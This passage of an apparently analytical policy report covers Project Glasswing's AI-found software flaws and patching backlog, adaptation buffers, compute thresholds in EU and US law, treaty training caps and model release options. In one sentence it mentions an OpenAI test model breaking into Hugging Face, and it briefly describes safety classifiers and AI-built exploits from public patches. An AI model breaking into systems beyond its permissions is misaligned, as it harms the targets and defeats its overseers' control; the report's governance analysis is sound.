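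Measures also differ in what they achieve when half finished. A patching campaign that runs out of time still does some good, because each installed patch removes one way for attackers to get in, whereas a law has no effect until it applies.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best test of the calculation so far, because its dates and part of its work are public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. According to the launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

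The lag for writing exploits ended on 28 August, 143 days after the launch, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters. Few defenders are likely to get better conditions than the first partners, who could use all 143 days because Anthropic had noticed the capability and chosen a response before it announced anything.

Within about six weeks, the partners and Anthropic had identified more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier model had helped it find two versions before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. But there is no public total for how many of their flaws the partners have fixed. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly, and those patches don't appear in Anthropic's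 counts.

The open-source results are easier to follow. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and published running totals.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | at least 1,587 | no figure | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 | 5,087 |
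| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The May figures for disclosure and patching come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith (2026)). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic (2026)). The source for September is *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity (2026)). Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked the project since its launch. The confirmed total for May covers only flaws the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these 6,202 flaws and found 1,587 to be real. Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

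By 8 September, eleven days after the lag ended, maintainers had patched 421 flaws, or 1.6% of the candidates. That percentage makes the project look worse than it was, because many candidates are not real flaws or not serious ones. Reviewers in May confirmed only 62% of the supposedly severe flaws as severe. In Garrity's September data, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Even among the flaws disclosed to them, maintainers had patched only 6% as of May and 12% as of November, seven months after the launch.

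### Why patching became the limit

A human reviewer has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then designs and releases a patch. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to review flaws, but its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) still describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" in October, when it had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000.

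Maintainers were under even more strain, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 known flaws that remained. That count overstates the backlog, because some reports are wrong and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but it grew by almost 3,000 in five months.

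This also casts doubt on the two-week average in the table of measures, which probably leaves out flaws that maintainers haven't fixed yet. A realistic plan should treat two weeks as the time to fix a flaw that someone starts work on immediately.

When reports go directly to maintainers without review, the maintainers have to review them. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 disclosed flaws had been reported this way. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes what happened at curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and 6 were real but of low severity.

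In June the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic's answer was reasonable then, because researchers conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw and the project was only two months old. The answer is much weaker in November, when the project is about seven months old.

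VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 new fixes between September and November. That number comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, which listed 217 fixes in total, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same eight weeks. The ledger must be incomplete, since VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Still, outsiders can't check about two-thirds of the fixes Anthropic counts. VulnCheck also questions how 94.2% of reviewed flaws can be genuine when 1,654 entries are duplicates. Both figures can be right because the dashboard counts a real flaw as genuine even if someone else had already reported it.

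Some of those duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people were therefore finding the same weaknesses, and attackers can too. VulnCheck knows of only two of the 442 that anyone has exploited, which suggests that attackers had not yet found them on a large scale.

Companies that own their code patched flaws far faster than volunteers did. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, about 100 a day, using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, without having to coordinate with volunteers. Early access to a better model shortened the search for flaws, but the search was no longer the slow step. More paid maintainers and reviewers would probably have made better use of the 143 days.

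### When a fix helps the attacker

A patch protects people only once they install it, and until then it can help attackers. Open-source projects usually publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. This used to take skill and time, or access to a frontier model.

Epoch AI's October experiment, in which GLM-5.3 attacked six Firefox releases, relied on this delay. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model used only information that was public when each version came out and needed less than two days each time. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers weekly, which may still be too slow.

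Each attack cost about $1,000, but preparing the experiment cost over $100,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending. The recent attacks also depended on an additional unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. But a criminal group could spread the preparation costs over many targets, and stronger open models have appeared since the experiment.

In the window calculation, a patch is therefore finished only when users have it. If an organisation takes the median 43 days to install a fix and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, the organisation is exposed for about six weeks. The order of work also matters, because once a capable open model is available, publishing thousands of fixes faster than people can install them could increase the danger. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening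 the time between testing and release.

Even quick patching can't stop every attack. According to figures from the security firm Mandiant, cited in Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out. Defenders need other layers of protection against those attacks.

### Starting before the capability exists

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". In her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it. In the window formula, a good forecast makes the time to notice negative. If officials see a capability coming three months ahead, need one month to decide and face a five-month lag, they have seven months to act.

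Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability for a limited time, and researchers can improve their forecasts, for instance by running trials that measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. Toner opposes trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading, because as costs fell, a government would eventually have to monitor anyone with a gaming computer.

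Most of the defences in Toner's examples don't depend on AI. They include teaching power and water companies which attacks to expect, planning for recovery, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling masks. Many take longer than a few months but are useful whichever model arrives first, so they are good candidates for an early start.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to find such measures. They trace harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the last three and takes the spread of the capability as given. Suppose a criminal wants to shut down a hospital's computers:

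- **Avoidance** makes the attempt less likely or more costly, for example through better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them across borders.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example through patches and shared warnings.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards, for example through spare systems, repair plans and compensation.

Glasswing put nearly all its effort into the kind of defence that requires separate work for each flaw. A hospital that can run on backup systems for a week is better protected against every flaw, including undiscovered ones. It can also prepare without knowing what the next model will do. However, backup systems are expensive, and a hospital that never suffers an attack may see the money as wasted.

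### Hazards that favour the attacker

More time helps only if defenders have something useful to do with it. Software is a fairly hopeful case, because a flaw stays fixed once everyone has the patch, and developers can use models to check new code before they release it. Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, and sees the present as the dangerous period because finding flaws is much faster than fixing them. Its forecast may be too optimistic, since new code brings new flaws and many old devices never receive updates.

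Biological attacks may be much harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design. A cure also needs trials, factories and distribution, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. In that case, a longer lag would delay the harm but not reduce it much.

Pilz and colleagues want governments to identify such capabilities early and prepare ways to restrict their spread. Toner's examples suggest that some defence is possible even here, because masks and DNA screening work against many biological agents. An analyst can estimate how much of the expected damage the available measures would prevent if the lag were a year longer. If they would prevent hardly any, the time is better spent on restricting the capability's spread than on adapting to it, even though it will eventually spread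 despite the restrictions.

### Slow defenders and early endings

The window also varied widely between defenders, which a single figure doesn't show. The next table gives the number of days between each group getting access to Anthropic's strongest cyber models, or to a tool based on them, and the publication of GLM-5.3's parameters.

| Group | Access from | Days before 28 August |
|---|---|---|
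| First partners, about 50 organisations | 7 April | 143 |
| About 150 more, including power, water and healthcare | 2 June | 87 |
| Security professionals in the wider access programme | 6 October | −39 |
| Open-source projects that ask for a scan | 8 October | −41 |

The last two groups could already use weaker public models, and some maintainers had been receiving Anthropic's reports for months. But the organisations with the most staff generally got the longest head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the best tools.

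Even well-funded organisations can be slow to fix known flaws. Lagonsin (2026), in *KYND*, reports a study of more than 2,000 organisations, including members of the main British and American share indexes. Eleven per cent were exposed to flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and 88% of those, or about a tenth of all the organisations studied, stayed exposed for at least six months although fixes were available. KYND sells analysis of cyber risk and so benefits from alarming figures, but Verizon's data also show slow progress. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before. The time available for action should therefore be calculated for the slowest defender whose failure would do serious harm. If a water company needs six months to install an update, a five-month lag is too short.

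The window can also close sooner than predicted. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. That same month David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. GLM-5.3 arrived 87 days after Anthropic's forecast. The forecast wasn't simply wrong, because it was about many companies, and GLM-5.3 is a single model that still trailed on long attacks. But a defender who had counted on six months would have lost about half of that time.

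Axios reported a two-week delay between Z.ai's announcement of the model and the release of its parameters. That delay was the only firm notice, and it is about as long as a maintainer needs to fix one severe flaw. Toner also suggests that someone could find a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking. There would then be no new release to watch for and no time to prepare.

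The best protection against the lag ending early is to do the most important work first. Defenders can begin by patching flaws that are easy to reach from the internet and affect many people, then move to less exposed ones. They should also put some effort into recovery plans from the start, because those plans are most valuable if the patching isn't finished.

### Faster progress within the same lag

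A stable lag can be misleading if the frontier speeds up. The length of cyber task that the best models could complete, measured by how long the task takes human experts, had been doubling every 5.7 months. At that rate, it grows 1.8-fold during a five-month lag. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed at five months, it would grow 3.4-fold. Open models would still be five months behind, but attackers would gain much more ability in each five-month period.

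Dangerous capabilities would also arrive closer together. Suppose one team of defenders needs three months to deal with each. If a new capability appears every six months, the team finishes three months before the next one arrives. If one appears every two months, six arrive in a year and the team can handle only four, leaving two unaddressed even though the window for each is as long as before. Toner is pessimistic about this, especially if economic and political upheaval come at the same time.

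Faster progress gives defenders with early access a bigger advantage over attackers who use open models. Pilz and colleagues add that a large developer can run many more copies of its model than an attacker can, which helps even when the models are equally good. Whether these advantages make up for the threat arriving faster depends on how much of the defensive work the models can do by themselves.

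In the Glasswing counts, Anthropic's models added about 29 candidate flaws a day from 22 May to 8 September, and about 215 a day from then until 2 November. Patching sped up only from 3.0 to 3.8 a day. Anthropic updates its totals in batches and may have scanned more code in the autumn, so better models don't explain the whole increase. But the number of flaws found grew with computing power, while the number fixed grew with the number of people available. Until models can also write, test and deliver patches that maintainers trust, governments and companies have to build up the workforce for patching before the next capability appears, because hiring and training reviewers can easily take longer than the lag allows.

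## Setting compute thresholds and revising them

A regulator can't examine every AI model, so it needs a simple way to choose which developers to look at first. Most rules for advanced AI use a compute threshold for this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

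Compute thresholds help officials choose which developers to examine. They do not measure danger, and a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP may be more dangerous than one trained with slightly more. But developers can estimate compute before training begins, whereas a capability test needs a trained model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes thresholds that trigger an audit before a large run starts. Officials who learn of a run that early use up less of the lag finding out what the model can do.

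### The thresholds now in law

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Model tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
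| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties only for firms with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
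| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York terms, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits, which no other state had required.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can contest that classification, and how the Commission can apply it to a model below the threshold. The guidelines also add a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which isn't in the Act, for counting a model as general-purpose. This threshold is only indicative, so a model that can only play chess isn't general-purpose even if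 its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers received one (Huxiu, 2026, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*).

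The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and some leading models fall between them. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American ones. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models also used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, by the company's own count. If that count follows California's method, they are not "frontier models" under SB 53. A company that has trained even one larger model still has duties under that law, but those duties may not cover the models most people use.

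Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Huxiu points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's duties might therefore not have applied to the OpenAI test model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a different reading, in which the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions. The Illinois law applies to development as well as deployment, but the main disclosure duties in Illinois and California begin at deployment. Whether laws apply before release matters for the lag because a developer may have a capability for months before releasing it.

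### More models cross a fixed threshold each year

When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, only four known models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly that number would grow. The table combines their figures with an Epoch AI list that runs to mid-2025. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Date | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
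|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| End of 2026, forecast | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast for the end of 2026 is the best available estimate of how many models are above the European threshold today. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens more models would probably cross it within months.

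The growth accelerates because developers have divided compute among models of different sizes in a regular way. If we sort models by training compute into bands that each cover a tenfold range, developers have used about ten times as much compute on each band as on the one below. Every band therefore contains roughly the same number of models, with about 15 new models a year in each band near the frontier. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the frontier rises by 0.6 of a band, and each year brings about nine more new models above a fixed threshold than the year before. The median forecast follows this pattern, with 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

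Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within the 90% interval. But they had fitted the method to data from the same years, so this check supports it less than a test on new data would. Their database also leaves out less notable models, which makes the forecasts too low. But the AI Act doesn't apply to models that nobody offers in Europe, so it could cover fewer models than they forecast.

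### Better methods bring a capability below the threshold

If training efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train takes 10²⁵/*a*ᵗ after *t* years. At a threefold annual gain, that is about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years, or roughly $640,000 of rented chip time at 2025 prices. It would be 1.5 × 10²⁴ at the 1.9-fold rate that researchers measured on small models, and 4.6 × 10²² at the sixfold rate that Epoch AI estimates. A developer could therefore reproduce the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023 while staying well below the threshold they chose.

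Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, although Moonshot trained it with only a little over half the compute at which the European threshold is set. Anyone can download it, so it also reached more people than most models above the threshold.

These two failures call for opposite corrections. To keep pace with frontier runs that grow fourfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years. To keep covering the original capability, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³. The two figures are about 1,700 times apart, and no single number can serve both purposes. (The officials who set export thresholds in the 1990s had it easier, because ordinary computers only ever pushed their number up.)

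### Hooker's criticism and the first-filter defence

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time, and that more compute doesn't reliably mean more risk. Better data and methods let small models overtake large ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) outperformed Falcon 180B (2023) with about a fifth of the training compute. Users can also add abilities after training. Hooker would keep thresholds but adjust them to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other signs of risk.

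Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended compute thresholds earlier that year. As Kumar and Manning describe their argument, compute is an initial filter that selects models for closer examination. It correlates with capability and is easy to measure. The filter can be crude if the developer of a wrongly selected model faces only some paperwork and a few tests. The regulator then decides which precautions the model needs based on the test results rather than the FLOP count.

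Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate new capabilities from old ones. Hooker's examples mostly compare models from different years. Mertens and colleagues found that compute predicts ability much better among models of the same period, especially at the frontier. A filter that selects the largest training runs should therefore catch most new capabilities when they first appear. It gets steadily worse at finding later models with the same capability, and it would have missed Kimi K2.5.

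The defence also holds only if the burden on a developer selected by mistake is small. The AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to the presumption itself, so a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP must comply or contest its status. A smaller developer might reasonably prefer a rule that required a short test first and imposed the remaining duties only if the results were worrying.

### Matching the revision to the goal

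| Change to the rule | Example | Goal it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the number as the frontier grows | A proposal to move the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP | Seeing new capabilities early with a limited staff |
| Lower the number for one hazard | The 10²³ threshold for biological models in Order 14110 | Tracking a known danger in a narrow class of models |
| Cover all runs close to the largest one | Every model within a factor of ten | Keeping the number of cases steady |
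| Add capability tests | The Commission's power to designate smaller models | Deciding which duties a model needs |
| Regulate companies | The $500 million revenue tests in American states | Maintaining security and oversight between releases |

Raising the threshold temporarily reduces the number of models it covers. By the median forecast, the EU would have 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 and only 24 above 10²⁶. But by the end of 2028 there would be 81 above 10²⁶, so after a tenfold increase in the threshold, the count would return to about the same level within two years. The higher threshold would also exclude some capable models, including GPT-5. That is acceptable if regulators want to see what is new, because they would learn little from inspecting a 2025 model that they couldn't learn from an open-weight equivalent.

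The Commission can change the European figure by itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. France and Germany have pushed it to raise the number to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also support a revision. Erben and colleagues proposed 10²⁶ FLOP with periodic reviews, according to Ansari's earlier paper on hardware controls. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and Ansari listed the threshold at 10²⁵ in September. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

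Lowering the threshold works only for a narrow class of models. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data contained four models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 54 above 10²³, though the data omits many of the smaller models in the second group. A general threshold of 10²³ would cover anyone who spent about $175,000 on a training run, including universities. Executive Order 14110 avoided this by applying its lower threshold only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, where far smaller runs could be dangerous.

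A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run can be updated without regular legislation. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the frontier, with little change through 2028. Regulators could record the largest run at the start of each quarter and apply the resulting threshold to new models for the next three months. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ and GPT-5 would barely meet it. But if one company trained a model with ten times as much compute as Grok 4, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and the rule would no longer apply to most rivals, even though their models had become no safer. The rule also fails if the leading company keeps the size of its run secret.

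Capability tests are a much closer measure of danger than compute is, and they can catch a small model that a compute threshold would miss. Their drawbacks are timing and coverage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues against making them the main threshold, because no set of tests can cover every risk from an advanced system. The tests must also be set up well, as the Japanese institute found when its first test scored GLM-5.3 below its predecessor. It would be sensible to use compute to select models for testing before release, and to test any widely used open-weight model regardless of its compute.

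Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* for regulating companies rather than models. Developers now update their models almost weekly, so it is hard to say when one model ends and another begins. Many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would also have missed those models, although they were plainly at the frontier. A company is a more stable target for regulation, and rules for it can cover internal models, security and research practices. Ball would make oversight voluntary, and developers certified by private bodies would gain protection from some lawsuits.

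A company rule with a $500 million revenue test protects small businesses, but it could exempt a start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains a very large model before it earns any revenue. A test based on spending would cover that start-up. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million. The number of operations that sum buys rises by only about 26% a year, much more slowly than the largest training runs have grown, and developers who match older capabilities for less than the threshold would remain exempt.

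### What counts towards the total

A regulator has to decide which compute to count before applying any threshold. This has become harder because developers now do so much after pretraining. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and 10²⁴ to generate practice data. Pretraining alone is below the European threshold, but the total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is just above it. The EU counts all three, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California also adds later retraining to the original run.

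Cumulative compute is harder to count when different companies train the same model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the base model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a company could add up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, costing about $3.5 million, without taking on a provider's duties. This spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes. But adding a narrow skill can take far less compute, so the rule is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous.

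Distillation creates a similar problem. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, generating ten billion tokens of its answers takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.02% of the European threshold. The student benefits from the teacher's whole training run, which could be 100,000 times larger and doesn't count towards the student's total. New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of over $5 million.

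The compute a model uses to answer is the hardest to include in a threshold. Ansari finds that none of the European, federal American or British rules counts it. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that normally needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training needs only 10²⁴ because the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos identify three other ways to stay below a threshold, which are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model into a larger one. A cumulative count can in principle include the compute used in those three, but it ends before the model is put to use, so it misses any extra compute used to answer.

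Adding the compute used to generate answers to the total would mostly measure a model's popularity. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10¹¹ operations per token. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day would therefore use 10²³ FLOP daily and reach a threshold of 10²⁵ in 100 days, even if every request were harmless. An attacker who used 100 million tokens to attack one network would account for only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the threshold.

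It makes more sense to leave the compute a model uses to answer out of the training threshold and include it in the capability test. Testers could score each model at several budgets, such as 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens per task. The largest budget should reflect what a serious attacker could afford a year or two later, since the cost of reaching a given score has been falling quickly. Cloud companies could also watch for suspicious use. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 proposed controls on model use already have a commercial technical basis, but none is adequate against a capable state, and fine-tuning removes the controls built into a model.

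Regulators also have to trust the compute totals that developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders that criticises basing the most demanding duties on developers' own declarations and calls for the capacity to check their compute. Outsiders can check the totals only roughly. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores, its figures were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on its list of 33.

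### Capping training by treaty

Some proposals would use compute thresholds to prohibit training rather than to select models for examination. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for verifying international agreements, four of which give figures.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, at MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | A ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and oversight of clusters above 16 H100s |
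| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | A ban on clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | A ban on clusters faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

MIRI wants the lowest caps because it expects superintelligent AI, built with anything like today's methods, to cause human extinction. A first filter can miss a model and still be useful, but on MIRI's view a single missed run could be fatal. The cap therefore has to stay below the compute that a dangerous system would need throughout the life of the treaty. If that system would take D FLOP with today's methods, the cap is K, and methods become a times as efficient each year, the cap lasts for

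ln(D/K) / ln a years.

Nobody knows D. If it is 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the largest known training run, the caps of 10²⁷ would give no protection beyond today. The lower caps would last as follows.

| Cap | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

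If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a cap ten times stricter would last about two years longer. Slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year would make the 10²⁴ cap last more than ten years longer. This is why MIRI's plan also restricts research into more efficient training. Without such restrictions, its cap would fail in less than two years if progress continued at 60-fold a year, MIRI's high estimate of the recent rate.

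A ban on large runs would slow research somewhat, because developers couldn't test methods that work only at scale. But Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware can't stop all progress. The 3.5-fold gain from their small experiments would shorten the life of a cap by about a year at the threefold rate. Small experiments cost very little and produce no unusual heat or power use that an inspector could find, so governments would have to watch researchers and publications instead. That is much more intrusive than counting chips and harder to reconcile with academic freedom.

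MIRI's separate limit on post-training addresses the models that people already have. Many open-weight models used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and governments cannot recall the copies by treaty. A limit of 10²³ FLOP would stop a large programme of reinforcement learning on one of these models, but not the kind of distillation that the Shanghai researchers did with Qwen2.5-72B, which needed about a ten-thousandth as much compute.

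The rule on clusters is meant to slow secret training. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach the monitoring level of 10²². Pooling machines over the internet weakens this protection. The Agora project, which ran mostly on consumer graphics cards, has already used more than twice the monitoring level. A treaty would therefore have to limit distributed training as well. Controls built into chips would take years to become common.

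On these figures, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP without limits on research might hold for two to six years. With effective research limits, it could hold for a decade or more, provided every country with many chips stayed in the agreement. A few years could be well worth having if researchers used them to learn how to control more capable systems. Opponents can reply that the world would also lose years of useful AI and have to give inspectors great power, so the case for a treaty depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is without one.

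Any treaty would also need a way to lower its cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly, because better methods would soon make any fixed number obsolete. Governments could instead agree on a schedule of reductions from the start. If the cap began at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell threefold each year, it would reach 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP after six years. That much compute costs about $2,400 at 2025 prices, so by then inspectors would have to enforce the cap on hobbyists too.

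## Deciding when and how to release a model

Limits on training can delay a dangerous capability, but once a developer has it, the running lag for everyone else depends mainly on who the developer lets use the model. The developer can reverse some of these decisions within minutes, for example by closing an account, but it can't take back a model file that thousands of people have copied.

### The options, from most to least reversible

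| Option | Can the developer reverse it? | Effect on the lag for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Rivals get no outputs to learn from, but outsiders may not know that the capability exists |
| Access for selected users | Yes, by closing accounts | Defenders can start early, and few outputs reach rivals |
| Public service with safeguards | Mostly, though copied outputs remain | The lag ends for ordinary uses, and rivals can distil the model |
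| Delayed open weights | Only until the publication date | The running lag gets a known end date |
| Immediate open weights | No | The running lag ends at once for anyone with the hardware |

A developer that keeps a model internal can use it to speed up its own research, which lengthens the lag for others, but nobody outside can prepare for what the model can do. Announcing the capability warns defenders, but it also shows rivals that the capability is achievable.

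A developer can give selected users access to a model without giving them a copy. The partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview through Anthropic and three cloud companies, so the parameters stayed on servers where Anthropic could cut off access.

A model offered as a public service depends on its safeguards to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 has the safeguards meant for general use. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers, and block those that look like help with an attack. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who slips slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous.

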